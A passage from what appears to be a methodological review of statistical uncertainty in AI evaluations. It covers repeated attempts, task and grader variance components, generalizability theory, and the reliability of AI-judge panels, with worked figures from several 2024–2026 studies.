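A small part of the 1993 research can separate the two explanations. Twenty-six pupils did two of the science tasks in May and again in October. The stable person-by-task component made up 32% of the variance, and the part that changed between occasions made up 59%. Compared with one task on one occasion, repeating the task on a second occasion would cut the relative error variance by about a third, while adding a second task would cut it by about half. A new task is still the better choice if it costs the same as a repetition,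 because it averages out both components. But repetition helps much more than it would if the whole person-by-task component were stable. The exact split is uncertain with only 26 pupils and two tasks, and some of the change between occasions may have been real, since pupils could have learned something in five months.

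## Tasks and repeated attempts in AI evaluations, 2024 to early 2026

In 2024, a typical AI evaluation gave a model one attempt at each task and reported the percentage it passed, without a standard error. Developers printed the highest score in bold, usually without testing whether it was significantly higher than the next, as Miller complained that year. The habit has lasted, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

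Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception. It gave intervals based on √(p(1 − p) / n), a formula that assumes pass/fail scores and independent tasks. Miller pointed out that these intervals were too wide for tests with partial credit and probably too narrow for reading tests, where several questions share a passage.

### Two proposals from 2024

Miller recommended clustered standard errors for grouped questions, which estimate the effect of the grouping from the data. He calculated them for MGSM, a maths test that asks each of 250 problems in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when the 2,500 questions were treated as independent. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large (the design effect), which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on two versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered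 standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

Miller also recommended several attempts per task. If a model's pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-task variance B is 1/12 and the within-task variance W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts then cut the variance of the mean by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and unlimited attempts would cut it by two thirds.

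Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also reduces W without extra attempts, but Miller advised against it. At temperature 0, a model always gives its more likely answer to a true/false question, so a pass probability of 0.6 becomes 1 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, W disappears but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the variance of a single score stays at 1/4. Averaging over more attempts could bring the variance down towards 1/12 at the normal temperature, but can't reduce it at temperature 0.

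Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, gave the opposite advice because they had a different aim. They wanted to know what score someone would get by repeating the same evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the scores from n complete runs, their 95% prediction interval for the mean of another n′ runs is

mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs now and three later, t is 4.30 and the interval extends 3.5s either way.

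They tested six models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, and repeated each test up to 30 times. With the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed, three runs were usually enough to get an interval less than one percentage point wide. But these settings also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger test from 55% to 59%, which supports Miller's other objection, that changing the temperature can change the quantity being measured. Temperature 0 is therefore a poor choice for estimating how a model performs at the settings people use, though it is reasonable for checking whether a result can be reproduced.

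### Do repeated runs change the ranking?

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 105 maths problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran each of these four settings three times. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings (apparently one for each run in each setting) put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs.

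That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a ranking of eight models, which form 28 pairs, counted as unstable if just two nearly equal models swapped places. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that going from one run to three did not change which models differed significantly from the top model, Grok-4. They also report that two runs removed about 83% of the inversions, but any two runs make up two thirds of the data in the three-run ranking, so close agreement was likely.

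Going from one run to three lowered the reported average standard error by only 5%, from 2.88 points to 2.73, so the intervals hardly narrowed. The mean intraclass correlation of 0.68 implies larger reductions, of about 11% for a claim about similar problems and 42% for a claim about these 105 problems alone.

### How consistent are agents?

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation, ρ, of agents on two benchmarks, usually with 64 attempts per task. They used the validation set of GAIA, which has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty and requires reasoning and tools. There, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across the levels for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. They also used 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which requires an agent to find and combine information from several documents. There, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight systems.

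They concluded that the estimate of ρ settles after 8 to 16 attempts on GAIA's first two levels and after about 32 on the third. Most of this settling comes from their formula, which estimates B as the variance of the tasks' average scores. An average of k attempts still contains some luck, so that variance is B + W / k. With two attempts, the formula overstates B by half of W.

We can check this against their results. For GPT-5 on Level 1, the 64-attempt figures imply that B is 0.184 and W is 0.054. With two attempts, the formula should give 0.211 for B and 0.211 / 0.265 = 0.796 for ρ. They reported 0.797. The same calculation for all six cases gives:

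| Agent and GAIA level | ρ reported with 64 attempts | ρ predicted with 2 attempts | ρ reported with 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.561 | 0.638 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.304 | 0.480 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.629 | 0.686 | 0.686 |

Subtracting W / k from the variance of the task averages can give a usable estimate from far fewer attempts. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) made this subtraction for 16 models on 99 coding problems. They used two or three attempts at half the problems to predict ρ on the other half, with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five attempts reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from having so few problems.

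Mustahsan and colleagues also argue that an agent's higher accuracy is trustworthy only if its ρ is higher too. On GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o passed 6.6% of attempts with a ρ of 0.30, and GPT-5 passed 44.2% with a ρ of 0.63. These figures imply that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o, although the paper describes it as much more consistent. W is about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two attempts at the same question would end differently about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 has the higher ρ only because its pass probabilities differ far more between questions.

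### Noise in a comparison of two models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls B "data noise" and W "prediction noise", and measures both for the difference between two models' scores on each task. Much of B cancels in this difference, as in the earlier example of planning a comparison, but the W of both models remains. Repeated attempts therefore help more than they do for a single score.

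On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice the standard error from data noise. At most a fifth of the variance of a difference was then between tasks. Wang's example for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, shows the effect on a comparison of two models that each pass about half the problems:

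| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate standard errors, one attempt per task | 12 points |
| Separate standard errors, many attempts | 8 points |
| Differences task by task, one attempt | 8 points |
| Differences task by task, many attempts | 2 to 4 points |

This helps explain why extra runs can determine which of two close models ranks higher even when they barely narrow the interval around each model's score.

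Wang also found that, with one attempt per task, the variance of the difference between two models of similar strength is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's scores. This is because models' pass probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.5, which makes W half of p(1 − p). If both models have the same pass probability on every task, B cancels and the two W terms add to p(1 − p). For two models that pass about half of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is then about √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 points. A reader can calculate this from a published table without seeing task-level results. This rule of thumb fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance.

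Wang's measurements also support Miller's argument about temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

A more precise average is useful only if the average matters. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 90% chance. If users can take a majority vote over many answers to each question, both models reach almost 100% accuracy.

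### The log-odds scale

All the variance components so far have been on the pass-rate scale. Many statistical models use log-odds instead, where a pass probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, 88% has 2 and 99% has about 5. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model that adds effects together can't predict a pass rate above 100%.

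*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) takes the simplest such model, the Rasch model, from educational testing. The model sets the log-odds of a pass equal to the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty.

Components on this scale can't be substituted into the formulas for pass rates. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with difficulties of −2 and 2. Here are the results for a model with an ability of 0 and another with an ability of 3:

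| Ability | Pass rate, easy tasks | Pass rate, hard tasks | B | W | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 0.017 | 0.102 | 0.14 |

The between-task variance is 4 for both models on the log-odds scale. On the pass-rate scale, it is more than eight times as large for the weaker model, because the stronger one is close to 100% on the easy tasks. The Rasch model has no separate within-task variance, because p determines it. To calculate an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, analysts conventionally set the within-task variance to π² / 3 ≈ 3.29, which gives 4 / (4 + 3.29) = 0.55 for both models.

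Whether model and task interact can depend on the scale. The two models are 3 log-odds units apart on every task, so model and task do not interact on that scale. In pass rates, the gap is 11 percentage points on easy tasks and 61 on hard ones. An evaluator who has fitted a log-odds model and wants to plan a test of mean pass rates should convert the fitted model's predictions into pass probabilities before calculating B and W.

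### NIST's mixed model

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the source of NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which treat question difficulty as a random effect and usually work on the log-odds scale for pass/fail scores. It tests the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

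NIST's summary compares the mixed model with two ways of averaging. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include variation between questions. Making several attempts per question and analysing them properly narrows both kinds of interval. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with even narrower intervals, but it depends on more assumptions, including one about the shape of the distribution of question difficulties. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

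NIST also used the mixed model to split the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" has questions on whether an argument is logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on Penguins in a Table, while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on Formal Fallacies. For pass/fail scores with the same mean, each difference implies the other, because the between-question variance B and the within-question variance W must add up to p(1 − p), here about 0.14. Extra attempts would improve the precision of a mean score more on Formal Fallacies, while more precise scores on Penguins in a Table would require more questions.

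Mixed models also connect this work with Miller's formulas. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the language models as fixed effects and the questions as random effects. This approach can compare many language models at once, and Miller's paired and clustered standard errors for two models are special cases of it.

### More variation than coin tosses

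If an agent has the same pass probability p on each of k independent attempts at a task, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution with variance kp(1 − p), which is 2.5 for ten attempts at p = 0.5. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports evidence of more variation than the binomial distribution predicts when p comes from a Rasch model. The paper uses results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

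They replaced the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, in which the pass probability for each combination of agent and task varies around the value that ability and difficulty predict. A parameter κ controls how much it varies. In the usual notation, the variance of the number of passes becomes

kp(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1) / (κ + 1)),

so the last factor is the design effect with ρ = 1 / (κ + 1). If κ were 4, ρ would be 0.2, and the variance for ten attempts at p = 0.5 would be 7.0 instead of 2.5.

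The new model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The extra variation could arise even if attempts don't influence one another. An agent that is unusually good at one kind of problem would produce the same pattern, because the Rasch model has no interaction between agent and task. In that case, more attempts at the same tasks would not average out the extra variation.

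### Intervals that count only reruns

An evaluator who runs a whole benchmark several times can calculate an interval from the spread of the total scores, as Blackwell and colleagues did. Every run uses the same tasks, so the interval reflects W but not B. A common alternative is to pool all the attempts as if they were independent.

Zhou and colleagues compared these choices with an interval that allows for new problems. Their models attempted each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, five times with each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74, and the models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts. For a model with a pass rate of 50% and that ρ, the formulas give:

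| Interval | Variance of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns only | W / (nk) | ± 2.2 points |
| All attempts pooled | (B + W) / (nk) | ± 4.4 points |
| New problems of the same kind | B / n + W / (nk) | ± 8.8 points |

The measured results were similar. The pooled interval was half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems themselves. With intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. For the median model, such an interval would be only 14% narrower with unlimited runs than with a single run.

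Pooling is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula, which would give ± 1.4 points for GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, but they report an interval of ± 8.7 points, which matches the variation between the 53 questions.

Critics say intervals based only on rerunning the same questions are too narrow, because readers usually take a benchmark score as a measure of a general ability. On the 100-question test by Blackwell and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 84% at temperature 0, and its prediction interval shrank to less than one point within 30 runs. An interval for other questions of the same kind would be about 14 points wide.

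Giving two models the same test does not solve this problem either. Wang imagines two models that each saw about half of 100 exam questions during training, chosen at random, and can answer only those. If one model saw five more questions than the other, it will score higher every time the exam is rerun, although neither would be better on a new exam.

A rerun-only interval is correct when the claim is about the tasks in the test. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are all public. Such an interval also suits a check on whether a system has changed. Blackwell and colleagues wanted to know whether Microsoft's and OpenAI's services behaved identically on the same 100 questions, so they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on them 90 times through each service. It averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a statistically significant difference. Uncertainty about other questions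 was irrelevant because the comparison concerned only those 100.

The wider interval is open to Loevinger's objection that test questions are rarely a random sample from any population. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent free problems on LeetCode and call the wider population an idealisation, so they report both intervals. An evaluator who rejects the idealisation can report the narrower interval alone, but then has no statistical basis for saying that one model is better at programming in general.

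Readers can sometimes tell that a published interval reflects only reruns of the same tasks, even if the developer doesn't say so. For a pass/fail score p on n tasks with k attempts each, the standard error is at least √(p(1 − p) / (nk)) if it accounts for the choice of tasks, and at most that if it reflects only reruns. If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks with five attempts at each, this threshold is √(0.16 / 2,500), or 0.8 percentage points. A published standard error of 0.4 points would therefore almost certainly leave out the choice of tasks.

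## Prompts and graders as sources of error, 2025 to 2026

To find out how much prompts and graders affect scores, researchers have to vary them deliberately, and several did so in 2025 and 2026.

### Human and AI raters of the same essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares human and language-model raters of a Chinese exam. Thirty students at American colleges each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models, including ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 responses from 0 to 6.

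The objects of measurement are the students, and both tasks and raters are random facets. These are the components that affect the students' order:

| | Human raters, stories | AI raters, stories | Human raters, emails | AI raters, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
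| Residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |
| Eρ² with two tasks and two raters | 0.755 | 0.646 | 0.719 | 0.514 |

For all four essays together, the coefficient is 0.81 with two human raters and 0.71 with two AI raters. The AI raters' residual is about 4.5 times as large as the human raters', so the AI raters disagreed much more about individual essays.

Disagreement of this kind averages out over a larger panel. Based on these components, the average of all seven AI raters would have a coefficient of 0.77 on the stories, slightly higher than that of the two human raters. On the emails it would reach only 0.58, and unlimited AI raters would raise it to 0.61, because extra raters don't reduce the student-by-task component.

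The usual measure of agreement between raters doesn't show this problem. Two human raters' scores on a single email task correlate at 0.85, but the coefficient for one rater and one task is 0.54 when generalizing to other email tasks. For the AI raters, the figures are 0.65 and 0.29.

Song and colleagues also tried mixed panels and found that one person and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. On the emails, however, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one person and one AI rater lowered the reliability, because the AI scores then made up two thirds of the average. All these estimates are rough because the study had only 30 students and two human raters. The seven models are also several generations behind current ones.

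### Total evaluation error

Messing applies the same theory to AI evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". His model includes effects for tasks, prompts, temperatures and graders, their interactions in pairs, and noise. Tasks and prompts are random, while graders and temperatures are fixed. With N tasks, V prompts and M graders at one temperature, the main terms of the predicted variance are

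σ²(task) / N + σ²(prompt) / V + σ²(grader) / M + σ²(task × prompt) / (NV) + σ²(task × grader) / (NM) + σ²(prompt × grader) / (VM).

The third term shrinks as the panel grows, just as it would if the graders were a random sample. Messing's intervals therefore include uncertainty about graders outside the panel. This makes them too wide for a claim about the panel alone, and in his simulations they contained the panel's value 99 to 100% of the time.

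His first demonstration uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded his work. Three graders judged 141 responses from four models. Each response counts as a task here, and "prompt" means the instructions to the grader, which came in five wordings. These are the largest shares of the variance of the mean:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Grader | 43.8% |
| Task (within hazard categories) | 20.8% |
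| Task × grader | 16.7% |
| Prompt × grader | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% |

The shares would be very different for single scores. For a single score, the task-by-grader component is about 54 times as large as the grader component, which means the graders disagreed far more about particular responses than about how strict to be in general. Averaging over 141 tasks mostly cancels the disagreements about particular responses but not the differences in strictness, so the formula divides the task-by-grader component by 141 as well as by the number of graders.

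Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many grades. Most of that gain comes from the graders. The published shares imply that three graders with one prompt would cut the error by about 40%, while three prompts with one grader would cut it by less than 20%. Running all five prompts, three graders and eight repeats would require 120 times as many grades as a single run with one prompt and one grader, and would reduce the error by only another 5%.

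When Messing left out each grader in turn, the three grader-related shares still added up to between 68% and 83%, so the result did not depend on any one grader. But three graders are too few for a precise estimate of how much graders vary in general. Messing also divided the sum of the graders' squared distances from the mean by three instead of two, which makes the grader component a third too small if the claim is meant to cover other graders.

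Another demonstration uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three AI graders, each using five prompts, judged 4,676 of these matches. Messing treated the average verdict of all 15 combinations as the true value and checked how often a simple 95% interval from one grader and one prompt contained it. This coverage rate was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000.

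With more data, the intervals contained the panel's value less often because they narrowed around the wrong value. For example, one combination might score a model two points higher than the panel does. With 100 matches, the standard error is about 4.9 points, and the interval still contains the panel's value 93% of the time. With 2,000 matches, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the interval contains the panel's value only 55% of the time.

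The human votes provide a separate check. When the graders rated answers from 1 to 5, the panel's average agreed with the human voter in 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for a single grader. When they instead chose the better answer, the figures were 69.6% and 68.3%.

Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to exploit. If a developer submits K versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the expected gain is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For 27 versions, the number of private Llama 4 variants Meta reportedly tested on Chatbot Arena, the gain is about two standard deviations. Messing estimates a gain of 56 points on the site's Elo scale with one grader and one prompt, and 32 with the full panel.

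### When a new prompt asks a different question

Prompt wording also made little difference in Messing's analysis of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that is scored with an answer key and needs no grader. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the mean, while the prompt terms accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts.

Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on a D-study, because the repeats added almost no information. Asking each question once worked better until the questions ran out. After that, the D-study plan switched to new prompts, which eventually halved the remaining error.

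Messing had written a fifth prompt but excluded it. It didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many of them wrote long answers that hit the length limit. If he had included the prompt and scored those answers as wrong, the prompt terms would have made up 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

Both figures are correct, but for different sets of prompts. The lower one, 2.7%, is appropriate for an evaluator who has checked that every prompt works. It is too low for a reader comparing scores from several laboratories, because any of them might have used a faulty prompt.

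Changing the format of a question can matter even more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about their preferences among 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and losing their memory between conversations, in five formats. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted its own choice. Two measured how much of an outcome a model would accept in exchange for points, one with the amount in numbers and the other in words. In the last, the model judged how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another.

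The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how its ranking of the 15 outcomes differs from other models' rankings. The variance component that stays the same across formats is 0.0279, the component that changes with the format is 0.1963, and the residual is 0.3279. The format-dependent component makes up 87.6% of the stable differences between models' profiles. In simulated data without a format effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and rarely more than 37%.

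With five formats and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 / 5 + 0.3279 / 25) = 0.35.

Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. That projection assumes that new formats would differ as much as these five do, but the five include near-duplicates. The profiles from choosing and from predicting one's own choice correlated at 0.99, and those from the two point-based formats at 0.86. The profile from choosing correlated with the two point-based profiles at only 0.01 and −0.29. The study therefore has closer to three independent formats than five.

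This analysis includes only five of the eight models because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few usable answers. Some outcomes had higher coefficients than the profile as a whole, such as 0.89 for differences in the models' stated attitudes toward human oversight. Hung found no stable differences between models on four outcomes, including weight deletion and memory, but five models are too few to rule such differences out.

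Under Messing's definition, these formats would not be variants of one prompt, because the form of the answer changes. The small effects he found from rewording prompts are therefore compatible with Hung's large format effect.

### Rotating graders at no extra cost

Running every grader on every answer is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose dividing the answers among the graders in a fixed rotation. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation questions scored from 1 to 10. Five models answered each question ten times and also graded all the answers. These are the variance components for each model's single scores:

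| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Attempt | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grader | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

If GPT-5.2 answers each question once and one grader scores everything, the variance of its mean score is

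(0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339 = 0.355,

so the standard error is 0.60 points. The grader accounts for more than 94% of the variance for every model in the table.

With rotation, each of the five graders scores 16 of the 80 answers. A grader's bias here means its difference from the panel's average, so the five biases add up to zero and the last term disappears. The variance falls to 0.016 and the standard error to 0.13, still with 80 verdicts. Picking a grader at random for each answer would give a standard error of 0.14, so most of the improvement comes from using several graders rather than from the exact rotation.

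The published scores imply that about 60% of the grader component, averaged over the five models, comes from graders being strict or lenient towards all the models, which can't affect a ranking. The other 40% comes from graders being strict or lenient towards particular models. For example, GPT-5.2 gave itself the highest score, and Qwen tied itself for first place although the panel as a whole ranked it last.

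Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did. With five verdicts per question, this happened in 51% of simulated evaluations with a single grader, 33% with randomly assigned graders and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, a single grader chose a different winner 20% of the time, while random assignment and rotation always matched the panel.

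### How many graders a benchmark needs

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 verdicts to find the smallest difference between models that these benchmarks can detect. Nine graders scored answers from at least 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5, where a system is one combination of a model and a prompt.

If a grader favours certain systems, adding tasks doesn't remove that preference. With one grader and unlimited tasks, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

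σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × grader)).

The height of the ceiling depends on the tasks and on which graders the claim covers:

| Task set | Ceiling, all nine graders | Graders needed for 0.80 | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
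| Tasks chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The numbers of graders are calculated for 30 tasks. Anand treats the result from the six current graders as the main one, because the other three graders were a deliberately weak model, an outdated model and a copy of a grader already on the panel.

The ceiling is an intraclass correlation, so the Spearman–Brown formula applies to it. Three graders would be enough to raise it from 0.600 to a reliability of 0.80 if the number of tasks were unlimited. With 30 tasks, MT-Bench needs 25 graders to reach 0.80, because extra graders don't average out chance differences in which tasks suit which systems.

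Changing the scoring method can help more than adding graders. Anand's general instructions required 18 graders on a matched part of the MT-Bench data, while MT-Bench's own instructions, with a ten-point scale and some reference answers, required only three. When graders instead chose between a system's answer and a fixed comparison answer, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this test had only 11 systems and four graders. The order of the answers also biased the results. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so an evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

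Anand estimates that a single grader on MT-Bench's 80 tasks can detect differences of at least about 0.54 points on the five-point scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. These improvements may still be real, because the threshold comes from comparing very different systems, and a grader's preferences may largely cancel when a paper compares two versions of the same model.

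When Anand first repeated the graders' verdicts, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored answers. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that the graders were almost perfectly consistent.

### Spearman–Brown on a panel of graders

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, used the Spearman–Brown formula to justify a panel of AI graders. They scored 49 models on emotional support, using five graders from different model families for part of the data. The graders' individual agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, and the formula gives a reliability of about 0.84 for the panel.

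Huang and colleagues concede that the five graders are not exchangeable. This matters most if someone uses the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the effect of adding another grader, since the new grader may not resemble the first five.

The paper also compares the panel's 0.84 with agreement between people, which it puts at about 0.45. If that figure describes individual raters, the fair comparison is with an average of five people, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.80. The 0.84 also does not show that the panel is right. On a set of real support conversations, the AI scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

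*CoEval* (2026) reports that the reliability of its panels matches the Spearman–Brown prediction to three decimal places, but both numbers come from the same variance components, so the match doesn't independently test the prediction. Wong and Paritosh's comparison with newly collected ratings did.

*CoEval* also shows that a larger panel can be less reliable. Its best two graders have a joint reliability of 0.70, which implies a correlation of 0.54 between them. If we add a third grader whose scores are pure noise, the average correlation between pairs falls to 0.18, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.40 for the three. The formula overstates the loss because it treats all the graders as equally good. The share of the panel's variance that reflects what the first two graders agree on falls only from 0.70 to 0.53.

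### Reliability statistics from a single grader

Many evaluators have only one grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three statistics that need neither a second grader nor an answer key. The first, KR20, was introduced for exams in 1937. The second, Φ(λ), adapts the dependability coefficient to a pass mark λ. It is the average squared distance of universe scores from λ, divided by the average squared distance of observed scores from λ. The third, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a pass or fail decision matches the one the universe score would give.

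Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers and gave usable verdicts on 180 of them. It was wrong on 4.7% of claims, nearly always because it marked a missing claim as present.

The next table gives the results for a pass mark of five claims, along with what a perfect grader would get on the same answers:

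| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| KR20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual share of correct pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

None of the three statistics shows that the second grader is perfect, and two of them make it look worse than the grader that makes mistakes. All three treat the ten claims as a sample from a longer list. Even with perfect grading, an answer would get a different total on another ten claims, and the statistics count that variation as error. This is appropriate for measuring how well an answer covers a topic, but it doesn't measure the grader's accuracy.

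KR20 also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a grader with a fixed error rate of 4.7% produced KR20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on the mix of answers. Zhu therefore criticises a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues for taking a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model was unfit to grade. The paper varied the grader's prompt, which does provide information about the grader.

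Zhu recommends calculating each statistic on the correct verdicts too, and reporting how often the grader wrongly accepts or rejects a claim. Without correct verdicts, the evaluator can at least vary the prompt and measure how much the scores change. The experiment covers one grader and 13 questions with usable results. If the 30 unusable outputs count as wrong decisions, accuracy falls from 92.8% to 79.5%. But the main argument doesn't depend on these figures, since the grader component can't be estimated from data from one grader with one prompt.

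### Errors that every grader shares

The grader component estimated from a panel reflects only the differences between graders. Suppose every grader adds ten points to one model's scores because that model writes longer answers. The differences between graders stay the same, as do the components that involve graders, and the ten points look like a real difference between models.

This can make an evaluation look more reliable, as in the earlier example of graders who all favoured longer summaries. If such a preference adds 0.10 to the model component in Brennan's example with three tasks and two graders, and length is unrelated to quality, Eρ² rises from 0.25 / 0.34 = 0.74 to 0.35 / 0.44 = 0.80, but the share of variance that reflects quality falls to 0.25 / 0.44 = 57%.

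A shared preference is counted in whichever component matches its pattern. If it favours all answers equally, it raises the overall mean. If it affects certain tasks, it looks like task difficulty. If it affects individual answers, it looks like an interaction of model and task. In the essay study, the AI raters' large student-by-task component on emails could therefore include mistakes that all seven made about the same essays. Rotation doesn't help either, as Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge, because a bias shared by the whole panel is part of the average they use as a reference.

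Correct answers from outside the panel make these errors visible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine AI graders with known labels on 1,000 items. The graders' errors correlate at 0.391 on average, so by Kish's formula the nine are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent graders. Unlimited graders with the same correlation would be worth only 2.56. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the graders had wrongly chosen the label "contradiction".

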